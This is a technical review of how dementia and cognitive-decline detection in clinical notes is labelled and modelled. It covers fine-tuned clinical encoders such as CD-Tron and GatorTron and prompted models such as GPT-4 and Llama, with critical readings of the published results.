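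*Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) compared dementia codes in Medicare claims with classifications from a national survey. The codes identified 50% of people with dementia, and the people they missed were younger and healthier than those they identified. Training labels based on these codes would therefore mark many of the mildest cases as negative, even though early detection is meant to find them.

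Diagnosis codes are also entered late. *Real-World Insights Into Dementia Diagnosis Trajectory and Clinical Practice Patterns* (2025) followed 581 outpatients in Connecticut and found a median of 342 days between the first recorded memory complaint and the dementia diagnosis. This delay affects models that forecast disease. *CARE-AD* (2025), for example, reports an accuracy of 0.53 in predicting Alzheimer's disease ten years before the diagnosis code, but the patient may already have been ill for years when the code was entered.

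### Labels from test scores and chart review

Test scores are closer to the condition itself, but a clinician has to give the test, so untested patients have no label. Scores are also difficult to collect. In the 2026 study by Wang, Amariglio and colleagues, 57,474 patients had a test recorded in structured fields, but 4,612 had no total score. Other results appear only in notes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) found 135,307 notes that mentioned one of three common tests. They used two language models to extract dates and scores from 765 notes, and 22 experts checked the answers.

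Scores can also mislabel patients with little schooling, and highly educated people may still score in the normal range after a real decline.

Reviewers who read the whole record can weigh such details, but their time is expensive. Kistler and colleagues drew 10,000 patients at random, but research staff trained by geriatricians reviewed the records of only 525. Kim and colleagues list a larger review, a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues in which experts reviewed the notes of 3,626 outpatients.

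Even skilled reviewers can find only what someone wrote down. In the North Carolina study, they found impairment in 8.6% of patients, whose average age was 74.5, although MCI alone affects an estimated 15% to 20% of older adults. If that estimate holds for these clinics, at least 79 of the 525 patients had MCI or dementia. In that case, the codes and drugs identified at most about a third of them, well below the reported sensitivity of 60%.

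### Labels made by software

Simple rules are the easiest way to label text automatically. Tyagi and colleagues sped up their annotation with "always patterns", rules that give every matching passage the same label. One pattern labels a passage as showing no impairment if "memory" comes before "intact" on the same line, so "memory poor, reflexes intact" would get this label. Another labels any passage containing "anticoagulation" as having no information about cognition, even if the passage also describes memory loss. The test set included passages labelled by these patterns, so the reported accuracy of 93% partly measures how well the model reproduced the rules.

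Language models use context and can label hundreds of thousands of notes, but researchers still need human labels to find the models' mistakes. For the 2026 study, Wang and colleagues had two annotators label 500 passages and a neurologist settle their disagreements.

The choice of passages to check can make sensitivity look too high, as may have happened in *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* (2026). For this study of brain scans, researchers used a language model to exclude patients with cognitive impairment or structural brain disease. The model screened 210,761 clinical summaries in two steps and discarded about 193,000 of them in the first. The researchers then checked 100 summaries and calculated a sensitivity of 96%.

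The model had flagged half of those 100 summaries, although flagged summaries were rare in the full collection. Two of the 25 from the first discarded group should have been flagged. If that rate held throughout the group, the model missed about 15,000 summaries, more than it flagged. Two errors are too few for a firm estimate, but even an error rate of 1% would mean about 1,900 missed summaries.

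Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-MINE*, had no human labels. They used codes and drug records to divide hospital patients into groups with normal cognition, MCI and dementia, then asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to mark symptoms in their discharge notes. Of 1,000 notes from the normal group, it marked trouble remembering recent events in 648 and missed appointments in 799. Some of these patients may have had undiagnosed impairment, but two thirds of them is unlikely in a group with an average age of 64. The model probably marked many symptoms that the notes did not mention.

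To check the labels, the researchers compared how common symptoms were in each group. Symptoms were more common in the impaired groups, and memory trouble appeared in 926 of the 992 notes from patients with MCI. Such a difference can occur even when many labels in every group are wrong, so this check cannot replace comparing the labels with human readings of the notes.

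## Fine-tuning a clinical language model to classify notes

A team can train a classifier on the sections it has labelled. Wang and colleagues' 2021 neural network started with little more than word vectors. Most later teams fine-tuned a transformer already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Sakai and Lam's *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (2026) reviewed 65 studies, of which 35 used fine-tuning and 17 used prompting.

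CD-Tron is the main example for cognitive decline. Guan and colleagues built it from GatorTron, a transformer pretrained mostly on clinical notes from a Florida health system. They attribute CD-Tron's high scores to this clinical pretraining.

### Learning from hidden words

GatorTron, like BERT and its relatives, is an encoder. An encoder processes a whole passage at once, so each token's vector can reflect the words both before and after it. During pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens.

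The usual masking method comes from *BERT* (2018). The program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with a marker that means "hidden" and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every selected position. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the random replacements discourage the model from simply relying on the token shown at a selected position.

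Suppose a passage contains "She forgets appointments" and the program hides "appointments". The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.90 gives 0.11. The loss for the passage is the average over the *m* selected positions:

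*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₘ) / *m*

To lower this number, the model has to learn which words tend to occur together, for instance that people forget appointments, names and pills. BERT was also pretrained to judge whether one sentence really followed another. GatorTron was instead pretrained to judge whether two neighbouring sentences are in the right order.

### The text behind ClinicalBERT and GatorTron

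BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which contain little clinical shorthand such as "c/o word-finding diff x 6 mo". In 2019 two teams continued its pretraining on clinical notes, and both models became known as ClinicalBERT. Guan and colleagues cite the version from Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), *ClinicalBERT*, while Tyagi and colleagues used the version from Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*.

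Both teams took their notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of about two million de-identified notes on intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. After the extra pretraining, Huang and colleagues' model recovered 85.7% of hidden tokens in notes from admissions it had not been trained on, compared with 49.5% for BERT. But intensive-care staff write mainly about acute illness, so these notes probably contain few remarks from relatives about missed appointments.

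GatorTron's notes are far more numerous and varied. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A large language model for electronic health records*, collected 290 million notes on 2.5 million patients of the University of Florida's health system. The notes dated from 2011 to 2021, came from more than 126 departments, including outpatient clinics, and contained over 82 billion words after de-identification. The team added 6 billion words from medical articles, 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and 0.5 billion from MIMIC-III, for a total of more than 90 billion.

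GatorTron comes in three sizes, all trained from scratch, with 345 million, 3.9 billion and 8.9 billion weights. ClinicalBERT has 110 million. Training the largest GatorTron took about six days on 992 graphics processors, whereas Alsentzer and colleagues needed 17 or 18 days on one to train ClinicalBERT.

### From a section to a probability

A pretrained encoder can predict hidden words but cannot yet classify sections, so researchers replace its word-prediction layer with a classification head, usually a single layer of randomly initialized weights. BERT-type models add an extra token to the start of every input. Attention lets this token draw on all the others, so its vector at the last layer, *h*, can serve as a summary of the section. In the smallest GatorTron, *h* has 1,024 numbers.

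The head multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. This gives a score *z*, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Take the invented note in which a daughter says her father has twice got lost driving to her house. It has about 25 tokens. Suppose the encoder reduces them to a summary of only three numbers, 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and the head's weights are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5, with *b* = −0.2. Then *z* = 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and *p* = 0.73.

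Fine-tuning compares this probability with the annotator's label *y*, which is 1 for a positive section and 0 for a negative one. The comparison uses binary cross-entropy:

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

If the model gives a section a 0.73 probability of being positive and the annotator marked it positive, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator marked it negative, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant right one.

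The training algorithm then works out how each weight affected the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the score *z* is *p* − *y*, here −0.27, so a higher score would reduce the loss. One plain step of size 0.5 on the head alone would raise *z* to 1.45 and the probability to 0.81, and the loss would fall to 0.21. In full fine-tuning, the algorithm also passes the correction back through every layer of the encoder and averages it over a batch of sections. It takes much smaller steps, because large ones could wipe out what the model learned in pretraining.

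When there are more than two categories, such as "impairment", "no impairment" and "no information" in Tyagi and colleagues' work, the head computes a score *C* for each. The probability of category *i* is e^(*Cᵢ*) divided by the sum of e^(*C*) over all categories. With two categories, this is the same as applying a sigmoid to the difference between the two scores.

The encoder needs this second stage of training to be useful as a classifier. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026) first used GatorTron without fine-tuning to decide whether a patient's cancer had spread. Its F1 score was 0.46, no better than guessing.

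### Notes longer than 512 tokens

BERT learned a separate vector for each of 512 input positions, so it cannot process inputs longer than 512 tokens. GatorTron has the same limit. Splitting notes into sections is one way to stay within it. The training sections from Massachusetts average 849 characters, or roughly 150 words, so most fit whole. Guan and colleagues cut off anything beyond 512 tokens and found that a lower limit could hurt performance. Tyagi and colleagues instead extracted 800 characters around each keyword.

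A longer text can also go through the model in overlapping windows. For questions about whole documents, Yang and colleagues used 446-token windows, each starting 396 tokens after the previous one. Neighbouring windows share 50 tokens, so a short phrase cut off at the end of one window appears whole in the next.

The researchers must then combine the windows' probabilities. Taking the highest one, as Balaji and colleagues did, lets a single window decide. Huang and colleagues, who wanted to predict readmission to hospital, worried that one misleading window could cause a false alarm. They used a compromise between the highest probability and the mean of all *n* windows:

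*P* = (*P*max + *P*mean × *n*/*c*) / (1 + *n*/*c*)

The constant *c* sets how quickly the mean gains influence as the number of windows grows. If one window out of ten scores 0.8 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.08, and with *c* = 2 the formula gives 0.20. The formula beat the plain mean by 3% to 8%. Lowering a single high score this way is a drawback for detecting memory problems, because one genuine remark in a year of notes may be the only evidence.

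A third way to handle long notes is to change the attention mechanism. The Longformer, which Hong and colleagues used, compares most tokens only with nearby ones and accepts up to 4,096 tokens.

### The first transformer studies

Hong and colleagues were among the first to apply a transformer to this task. They started with 1,000 randomly chosen patients whose records experts had reviewed and kept the 767 who had progress notes. They used 690 of these patients for training and tuning and 77 for testing. They fine-tuned the Longformer for four epochs, or passes through the training data, and compared it with three regression models. The first used diagnosis codes and dementia drugs, the second used counts of matches to 15 groups of keyword patterns, and the third used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), word counts that give rarer words more weight.

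| Model | AUROC | Missed, of 34 with a concern | False alarms, of 43 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes and drugs | 0.79 | 14 | 0 |
| Keyword patterns | 0.88 | 8 | 4 |
| TF-IDF regression | 0.90 | 5 | 6 |
| Longformer | 0.93 | 7 | 1 |

The Longformer misclassified eight patients and the TF-IDF model eleven, an improvement that Hong and colleagues call marginal. However, the Longformer missed two more patients than the TF-IDF model did, possibly in part because of how it combined windows. Each patient received the label given to most of their windows, so a concern that appeared in only a few windows could be outweighed by the rest.

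Individual words already carried much of the information. In the regression, the two most closely associated with a concern were "dementia" and "memory", while "daughter" came third and "accompanied" sixth, evidently because patients with failing memory tend to bring someone to their appointments. This is a useful clue, but it would work less well for people who live far from their family.

Tyagi and colleagues reported a larger gain a year later. They trained on 90% of 8,656 passages from 2,487 patients and tested on the rest. ClinicalBERT classified 93% of the test passages correctly, compared with 84% for a TF-IDF regression. It also had a higher AUROC (0.98 vs. 0.95), sensitivity (0.91 vs. 0.83) and specificity (0.96 vs. 0.92).

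The paper explains the difference with sentences such as "Patient is caregiver for wife who has dementia". In a word count, "dementia" raises the score, whereas a transformer can connect the word to the wife. The words most strongly correlated with the labels in the paper's data included "intact", "oriented" and "homicidal", which are standard wording in a mental status examination. The regression was therefore relying partly on whether a passage contained such wording.

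Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the different tasks. A year of one patient's notes tends to repeat the evidence, so a word count can pick it up. Tyagi and colleagues used only passages that contained a dementia-related keyword, so the keyword's presence revealed little and a model had to rely on context. However, some of the test labels came from rules, and the transformer may just have been better at reproducing those rules.

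### CD-Tron

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned GatorTron on 4,949 of the labelled sections from Massachusetts, the keyword-filtered data set I. They do not state which of the model's three sizes they used. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, rose to 0.00002 at the start of training and then fell steadily. They stopped after two epochs because further training risked overfitting to these sections.

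The model's test set was 1,996 randomly chosen sections from data set II, 69 of them positive. Three smaller transformers were fine-tuned for comparison. BERT had been pretrained on general text, BioBERT also on medical articles, and ClinicalBERT also on intensive-care notes. The transformer scores in the table are averages over five training runs.

| Model | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
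| Logistic regression | 0.816 | 0.580 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| Support vector machine | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.702 | 0.742 |
| Random forest | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.894 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.876 | 0.952 |
| BERT | 0.811 | 0.965 | 0.881 | 0.934 |
| BioBERT | 0.840 | 0.945 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| CD-Tron | 0.881 | 0.983 | 0.929 | 0.980 |

The random forest missed 12 of the 69 positive sections and raised 13 false alarms. On average, the three smaller transformers missed two to four sections and raised 12 to 16 false alarms, while CD-Tron missed about one and raised about nine. Each transformer's F1 score varied by about 0.01 from run to run, so CD-Tron's lead of 0.04 over BioBERT is unlikely to be due to random variation in training. CD-Tron also beat GPT-4, which scored 0.803 when Guan and colleagues prompted it on the same task. But every run used the same 69 positive sections, and a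 different sample could give a different gap.

Guan and colleagues also print the full count of right and wrong answers:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| CD-Tron flagged the section | 68 | 8 |
| CD-Tron did not flag it | 1 | 1,919 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 98.6%, a PPV of 89.5% and an F1 of 0.938. All three are a little above the averages, so the counts apparently come from one of the five runs.

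Guan and colleagues print text from two of the nine errors. One is a section that CD-Tron missed, a checklist of goals for a patient receiving care at home. Most of it concerns physical tasks, planning ahead and the risk of choking, but one line reads "Mental Status - Impaired" and another sets the goal that the patient's mental state should allow them to live safely at home. They attribute the miss to weak evidence. The other error is a false alarm on the section about the woman on ibrutinib, and that section's negative label is open to dispute.

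The positive label of the missed section is also debatable, because an impaired mental state may be due to delirium or depression, and the labelling rules count vague signs as negative. At this level of accuracy, some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, in which case further gains on this test would be weak evidence of better models.

### What SHAP scores explain

Guan and colleagues calculated SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values to help clinicians see why CD-Tron flags a section. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here it divides the model's score among the tokens.

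A model might score a section containing only the words "memory" and "worse" at −2 with both words hidden, −1 with only "memory" visible, −1.5 with only "worse" visible and +1 with both visible. Adding "memory" first raises the score by 1, and adding it after "worse" raises it by 2.5, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.75. The same calculation gives 1.25 for "worse". The two values add up to 3, the total rise in the score from −2 to +1. A section of 200 tokens has far too many combinations to try them all, so software estimates the values from a sample.

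Across the positive sections of the test set, "memory" had the highest average value, 1.36, followed by "dementia" at 0.68 and "cog" at 0.58. "Neurocognitive", "cognitive", "cognition" and "fluency" came next. These words are sensible for the task, and reassuringly, none is a doctor's name or clinic address. But they account for only about a third of the total, with the rest spread over 4,156 other features.

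The ranking does not explain why CD-Tron beats simpler models. "Dementia" and "memory" also top the list from the 2020 TF-IDF regression, and nearly any model trained on these notes would favour them. CD-Tron's advantage presumably comes from how it handles phrases like "memory intact" or a mention of a wife's dementia, which the ranking cannot show because it averages over positive sections.

Guan and colleagues also argue that SHAP ensures that standard template text has little influence on the predictions, but SHAP only measures influence after training and doesn't limit it. If the model relied on a template, the template's words would receive high SHAP values. The team's manual check of sample notes is the more relevant safeguard, though they give no figures for it.

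SHAP values also describe the model, not the patient. A high value for "memory" means that the word raised the score, whether or not the patient's memory is failing. Attention weights are an even weaker guide to which words affect the prediction. Huang and colleagues proposed using them to interpret ClinicalBERT, but Guan and colleagues rejected them, citing studies in which tokens with high attention weights did not always matter to the prediction.

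### Did clinical pretraining cause the gain?

Guan and colleagues attribute CD-Tron's lead to pretraining on a much larger collection of clinical notes. Their comparison cannot establish this, because GatorTron differs from the smaller transformers in several ways. It was pretrained on over 150 times as much clinical text as ClinicalBERT, even its smallest version has three times as many weights, and it has its own vocabulary. A fair test would need to vary these factors one at a time.

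Several teams have made such comparisons, mostly on other tasks. In one common test, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a sentence in a patient's history. In another, which *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used to evaluate a newer encoder, the model decides which of 14 conditions a hospital note mentions.

| What changed | Models | Test | Before | After | Source |
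|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care notes added | BERT to ClinicalBERT | Cognitive decline, F1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | Guan and colleagues |
| Intensive-care notes added | BioBERT to ClinicalBERT | Medical inference, accuracy | 80.8 | 82.7 | Alsentzer and colleagues |
| Four times as much text | GatorTron, smallest size | Medical inference, accuracy | 86.4 | 86.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| 26 times as many weights | GatorTron, smallest to largest | Medical inference, accuracy | 86.7 | 90.2 | Yang and colleagues |
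| Medical articles and clinical notes added | ModernBERT to BioClinical ModernBERT | 14 conditions, F1 | 48.4 | 58.1 | Sounack and colleagues |

The only near-controlled comparison on the cognitive decline sections shows no clear benefit from pretraining on clinical notes. ClinicalBERT, which is BERT with extra pretraining on such notes, had a slightly lower F1 than BERT, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Its AUPRC was higher (0.952 against 0.934), so it may have ranked the sections somewhat better. The pretraining notes came from intensive care, and outpatient notes might have helped more.

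The amount of training text also has a modest effect. Yang and colleagues trained the small GatorTron on a quarter of the text and on all of it. The version trained on all of it scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher on most tests and a point lower on a set of questions about medication. Increasing the number of weights helped more, at least on the inference test.

Yang and colleagues also compared GatorTron with BioMegatron, which was trained on medical articles and Wikipedia but not on patients' notes. GatorTron's smallest version scored 86.7% on natural language inference, and BioMegatron scored 83.9%. The paper describes BioMegatron as similar in size in one place and as having 1.2 billion weights in another, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training on clinical text.

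Sounack and colleagues provide the strongest support for specialised pretraining, with a gain of almost 10 points. In the larger version of their model, the gain was only 2.5 points, from 58.3 to 60.8, so a larger general model had already closed most of the gap. The test notes also come from MIMIC-III, which was part of the pretraining text. The model had not seen the labels, but pretraining on the same hospital's notes, or even on the test notes themselves, may have helped it. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their pretraining and test admissions separate. Alsentzer and colleagues did not separate theirs, and they expected the effect to be negligible.

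Clinical pretraining therefore probably helps, but its contribution to CD-Tron's lead is unknown. Measuring it would require fine-tuning the quarter-corpus GatorTron, or a general model of the same size, on the same 4,949 sections.

### Newer encoders and larger rivals

BioClinical ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as GatorTron, so it can process most notes whole. Two thirds of its attention layers compare each token only with nearby tokens, which keeps the computation manageable. It was pretrained on 50.7 billion tokens from medical articles and 2.8 billion from 20 sets of clinical text, though more than 95% of the clinical text came from MIMIC databases. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) adapted the same general model to medicine using article abstracts, intensive-care and other hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, and descriptions of medical codes.

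A longer input limit does not guarantee better results. On the test with 14 conditions, two older clinical models that accept 4,096 tokens scored 26.5 and 46.4, although both were trained on MIMIC-III notes. ClinicalBERT, which accepts 512 tokens, scored 25.8. Sounack and colleagues did not test their model on the Massachusetts sections, where a long input would matter less because most sections are short. It could help when one section of a note mentions a patient's confusion and another explains it.

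General generative models now match GatorTron on some clinical tasks. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*, trained four models to decide whether one event in a discharge summary came before, after or during another. They mainly used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. With this method, the smallest GatorTron had about 7 million trainable weights instead of 345 million and reached an F1 of 87.6, slightly above the 86.9 from full fine-tuning.

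The largest GatorTron did no better, scoring 87.3. Llama 3.1-8B, a general model from Meta with about as many weights, scored 89.2. Yang and colleagues found that larger GatorTron models performed better, but these scores show that the advantage does not carry over to every task. Neither does the advantage of pretraining on clinical text rather than on a much larger general corpus.

The lung cancer study by Balaji and colleagues gave a less favourable result for fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned the smallest GatorTron on the notes of 463 patients, setting some aside for tuning, and compared it on 116 other patients with two much larger models that received only written instructions. For spread to any part of the body, F1 was 0.72 for GatorTron, 0.76 for Llama 3.1-70B and 0.80 for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, with overlapping intervals. For spread to the brain the gap was much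 wider, with 0.50 for GatorTron and 0.79 for Llama.

GatorTron's task was harder than those figures suggest. Only about 15% of the patients had cancer in the brain, so it had fewer than 80 positive training examples, compared with CD-Tron's 1,453. The labels came from a cancer registry that was sometimes wrong, and fine-tuning, unlike prompting, trains a model on those errors. CD-Tron outperformed GPT-4 because it was trained on thousands of carefully labelled sections. A hospital with only a few hundred may do better with a large model and good instructions.

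## Prompting general language models to read notes

A hospital that cannot label thousands of note sections can write instructions for a large general model instead. Such a model has already learned a wide medical vocabulary in pretraining, including the names of dementia drugs and memory tests, so the instructions mainly have to define the task.

### From instructions to an answer

GPT-4, Llama and similar models learned in pretraining to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Their developers then trained them further on requests paired with good replies, so that the most likely continuation of a question is an answer. To classify a note section, a program puts the instructions and the section into one text and has the model continue it. If the text ends with the question "Does this section show cognitive decline?", the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3.

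A setting called temperature then controls how the program picks a token. The model computes a score *Cᵢ* for every token *i* in its vocabulary. At temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is e^(*Cᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of e^(*C*/*T*) over all tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program in this example would answer "no" in three runs out of ten. At 0.1, the odds of "yes" rise from 7 to 3 to (7/3)¹⁰, almost 5,000 to 1, so the answer is nearly always "yes". At 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

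The simplest prompt is a bare question. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data*, began with "Is this note indicative of any cognitive concern, yes or no?" With this prompt, a small Llama 3 model wrongly flagged 36 of 45 patients who had no concern. A neurologist then helped to write a definition of a concern and an instruction to ignore risk factors and normal test results. With the final version, the model wrongly flagged 3 of 32. (The totals differ because the researchers left out patients for whom the model gave no usable answer.)

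A prompt must also specify the format of the reply, since software has to read thousands of replies. Du and colleagues asked for a yes or no and the keywords behind it, in JSON, a text format with named fields. Shao and colleagues had their model choose symptoms from a closed list or return "none", which prevents long explanations that software cannot easily read. But the model also marked many symptoms in the notes of cognitively normal patients, which suggests that a closed list does not make the choices correct.

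Some prompts ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Wu, Wyss and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Assessment of Dementia Patients Using Large Language Models*, with seven models predicting cognitive assessment results from a year of notes. The step-by-step reasoning made the answers easier to interpret but did not consistently make them more accurate.

Researchers can also add labelled sections to the prompt as examples, which become part of the text the model continues. This is known as few-shot prompting. The examples can be the same for every note, or a program can retrieve the most similar ones for each. A separate model turns the note and every labelled section into vectors, placing texts with similar content close together, and the program adds the nearest few sections to the prompt. For a note about getting lost while driving, it might retrieve other remarks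 about driving.

Error-based instructions are a further option. Researchers run a prompt on labelled sections, read the mistakes and add a paragraph that warns against them.

### GPT-4 on the Massachusetts sections

In a literature search up to May 2023, Du and colleagues found no study that had used a generative model to detect cognitive decline early. They compared GPT-4 with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They ran GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud and Llama 2 on Amazon's, both set up to comply with US health privacy law.

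From the keyword-filtered sections, they set aside 200 for developing prompts and kept the other 4,749 as a pool of examples. They first tried five prompt templates on ten sections to see whether the models answered both questions, whether there was decline and which keywords showed it. GPT-4 did so every time with its best template, and Llama 2 eight times out of ten. They then measured accuracy on the 200 sections, of which 47 were positive:

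| Model and prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, task description | 52.0% |
| GPT-4, task description and further guidance | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with five retrieved examples | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 with error-based instructions | 93.0% |

A program that always answered "no" would have scored 76.5%, more than Llama 2 did. GPT-4 also outperformed Llama 2 at extracting scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, an older cognitive test. It did so with 83% accuracy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*.

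Adding examples to the prompt did not help GPT-4. The researchers tried four ways of choosing five examples: at random, from sections that GPT-4 had got wrong, from the centres of five clusters of similar sections, and by retrieval. Retrieval worked best, but with it GPT-4 got 170 sections right, compared with 173 without examples. A possible reason is that two sections can cover similar subjects but have opposite labels, such as "memory intact" and "memory impaired".

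The error-based instructions corrected a net 13 sections. Some of this gain may be specific to the 200 sections, because the researchers wrote the instructions after reading GPT-4's mistakes on those same sections. The fairer test is the separate set of 1,996 random sections, on which they compared GPT-4 with the neural network and XGBoost from the 2021 study:

| Model | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 | Sections wrong |
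|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.7% | 91.4% | 80.3% | 31 |
| Neural network | 77.8% | 92.7% | 84.5% | 23 |
| XGBoost | 79.3% | 92.7% | 85.4% | 22 |
| Majority vote of the three | 90.2% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 11 |

The percentages in the preprint by Du and colleagues imply that GPT-4 found 63 of the 69 positive sections and raised 25 false alarms, while XGBoost found 64 and raised 17. Du and colleagues correctly conclude that GPT-4 did not outperform the trained models, but the evidence that it was worse is weak. GPT-4 was wrong on 28 sections that XGBoost got right, and XGBoost was wrong on 19 that GPT-4 got right, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 therefore came close to models trained on 4,949 labelled sections, using a prompt that the researchers had tuned on 200.

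### Why voting helped

The majority vote counted a section as positive if at least two of the three models flagged it. At least one model was wrong on 63 sections, but on 52 of them the other two were right, so the vote was still correct. Two models were wrong on nine sections and all three on two, so the vote was wrong on 11.

GPT-4 improved the majority vote because its mistakes differed from those of the other two models. The neural network and XGBoost had learned from the same labelled sections and shared eight errors, whereas GPT-4 shared four with the network and three with XGBoost. Each of these counts includes the two sections that all three models got wrong. GPT-4 had the deciding vote on the 29 sections where the two trained models disagreed, and it was right on 26 of them. Where the trained models agreed, they outvoted GPT-4, which removed most of its false alarms.

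In a majority vote of three models, the third vote matters only when the first two disagree. A hospital could therefore run the two cheaper models on every section, send GPT-4 only the 29 on which they disagree (1.5% of the total), and get the same result.

The gain over XGBoost alone is probably not due to chance. Of the 15 sections on which the vote and XGBoost differed, the vote was right on 13. However, a single fine-tuned transformer can do as well as the vote. CD-Tron made nine errors on the same test sections in the run for which Guan and colleagues reported the counts.

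Du and colleagues also had two informaticians and a physician review the errors. GPT-4 handled negation, ambiguous terms and context better than the older models. But it sometimes overinterpreted subtle remarks, and at other times gave a negative answer despite strong evidence. It also misread some test results and overlooked some treatments and visits that pointed to cognitive decline.

GPT-4 was the only model whose frequent keywords included dementia drugs, such as donepezil and its brand name Aricept. The experts' list also omitted them. The notes were written before the patients' first code for mild cognitive impairment, so some doctors had apparently prescribed a dementia drug before anyone entered that diagnosis. However, GPT-4 generated these keywords to explain its answers, and they may not be the words that produced those answers.

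### Automating the search for a better prompt

Revising a prompt by hand takes expert time. In TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, researchers at Mass General Brigham describe their attempts to do this as inconsistent and hard to scale. Tian and colleagues therefore built a workflow in which language models revise the prompt.

They used 3,338 whole notes from 200 patients, whom reviewers had already classified as having a cognitive concern or not. Half of the 100 patients in the refinement set had a concern, as did 33 of the 100 in the validation set, which played no part in writing the prompts. The language model was Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and is small enough to run on a hospital's own server. The workflow has six "agents", each with its own role and instructions, and runs in a loop:

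1. The Specialist reads each note with the current prompt and gives a yes or no with a reason.
2. The Evaluator marks a patient as having a concern if any note received a "yes", then compares the results with the reviewers' labels.
3. If sensitivity is below 0.8, the Sensitivity Improver searches the notes of missed patients for evidence. If specificity is below 0.8, the Specificity Improver looks for the causes of false alarms.
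4. One of two Summarizers combines the suggestions into a new prompt for the Specialist.

The loop ends when sensitivity and specificity both reach 0.8, when sensitivity changes by less than 0.1, or after three rounds.

Two rounds of prompt revision were enough, but the researchers had to intervene. The first new prompt lowered specificity from 0.20 to 0.05. The researchers had already given their written guideline on cognitive concerns to a Summarizer. They then gave it to the Specificity Improver too, and the next prompt reached a specificity of 1.00.

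That final prompt contains a mistake that a clinician would probably have caught. It lists seven criteria and makes the answer "yes" if any one applies, but two of them are preserved independence in daily life and the absence of delirium or major psychiatric illness. These help define mild cognitive impairment when there is also a measured decline, but on their own they describe most healthy people, so the prompt would flag almost everyone if followed literally. Llama 3 flagged nobody without a concern, so it evidently did not follow the prompt literally. A model that follows instructions more closely could give very different results with the same prompt.

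The specificity of 1.00 in the refinement set was based on only 23 of the 50 patients with no concern. The researchers classed patients as "uncertain" when the model's replies were malformed or inconclusive, and left them out of the scores. This removed 33 of the 100 patients, 27 of whom had no concern. Some of the unusable replies were summaries of the note or strings of random numbers. In the validation set, only two patients were uncertain, and the automatic prompt had a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.97 for the best expert prompt.

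The journal version, *An autonomous agentic workflow for clinical detection of cognitive concerns using large language models*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026. The research group describes it in CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026). The workflow now has five agents, without the Evaluator, and uses the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) gives the F1 scores for both sets of patients, which resemble those in the preprint:

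| Version and prompt | Refinement set, F1 | Validation set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, automatic | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 2025, expert | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2026, automatic | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 2026, expert | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In CLAI, the experts' prompts scored higher than the agents' on new patients in both versions, though the sets are small. The paper presents the result as agents outperforming human prompt engineering, but that holds only for the refinement set, whose errors the agents used to write the prompt.

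### The fall in sensitivity

In the 2026 version, sensitivity fell from 91% in the refinement set to 62% in the validation set, while specificity was 98%. The researchers attribute the fall to lower prevalence, since 33% of the validation patients had a concern, compared with half of the refinement patients. Lower prevalence reduces PPV, but it does not by itself change sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients who have a concern.

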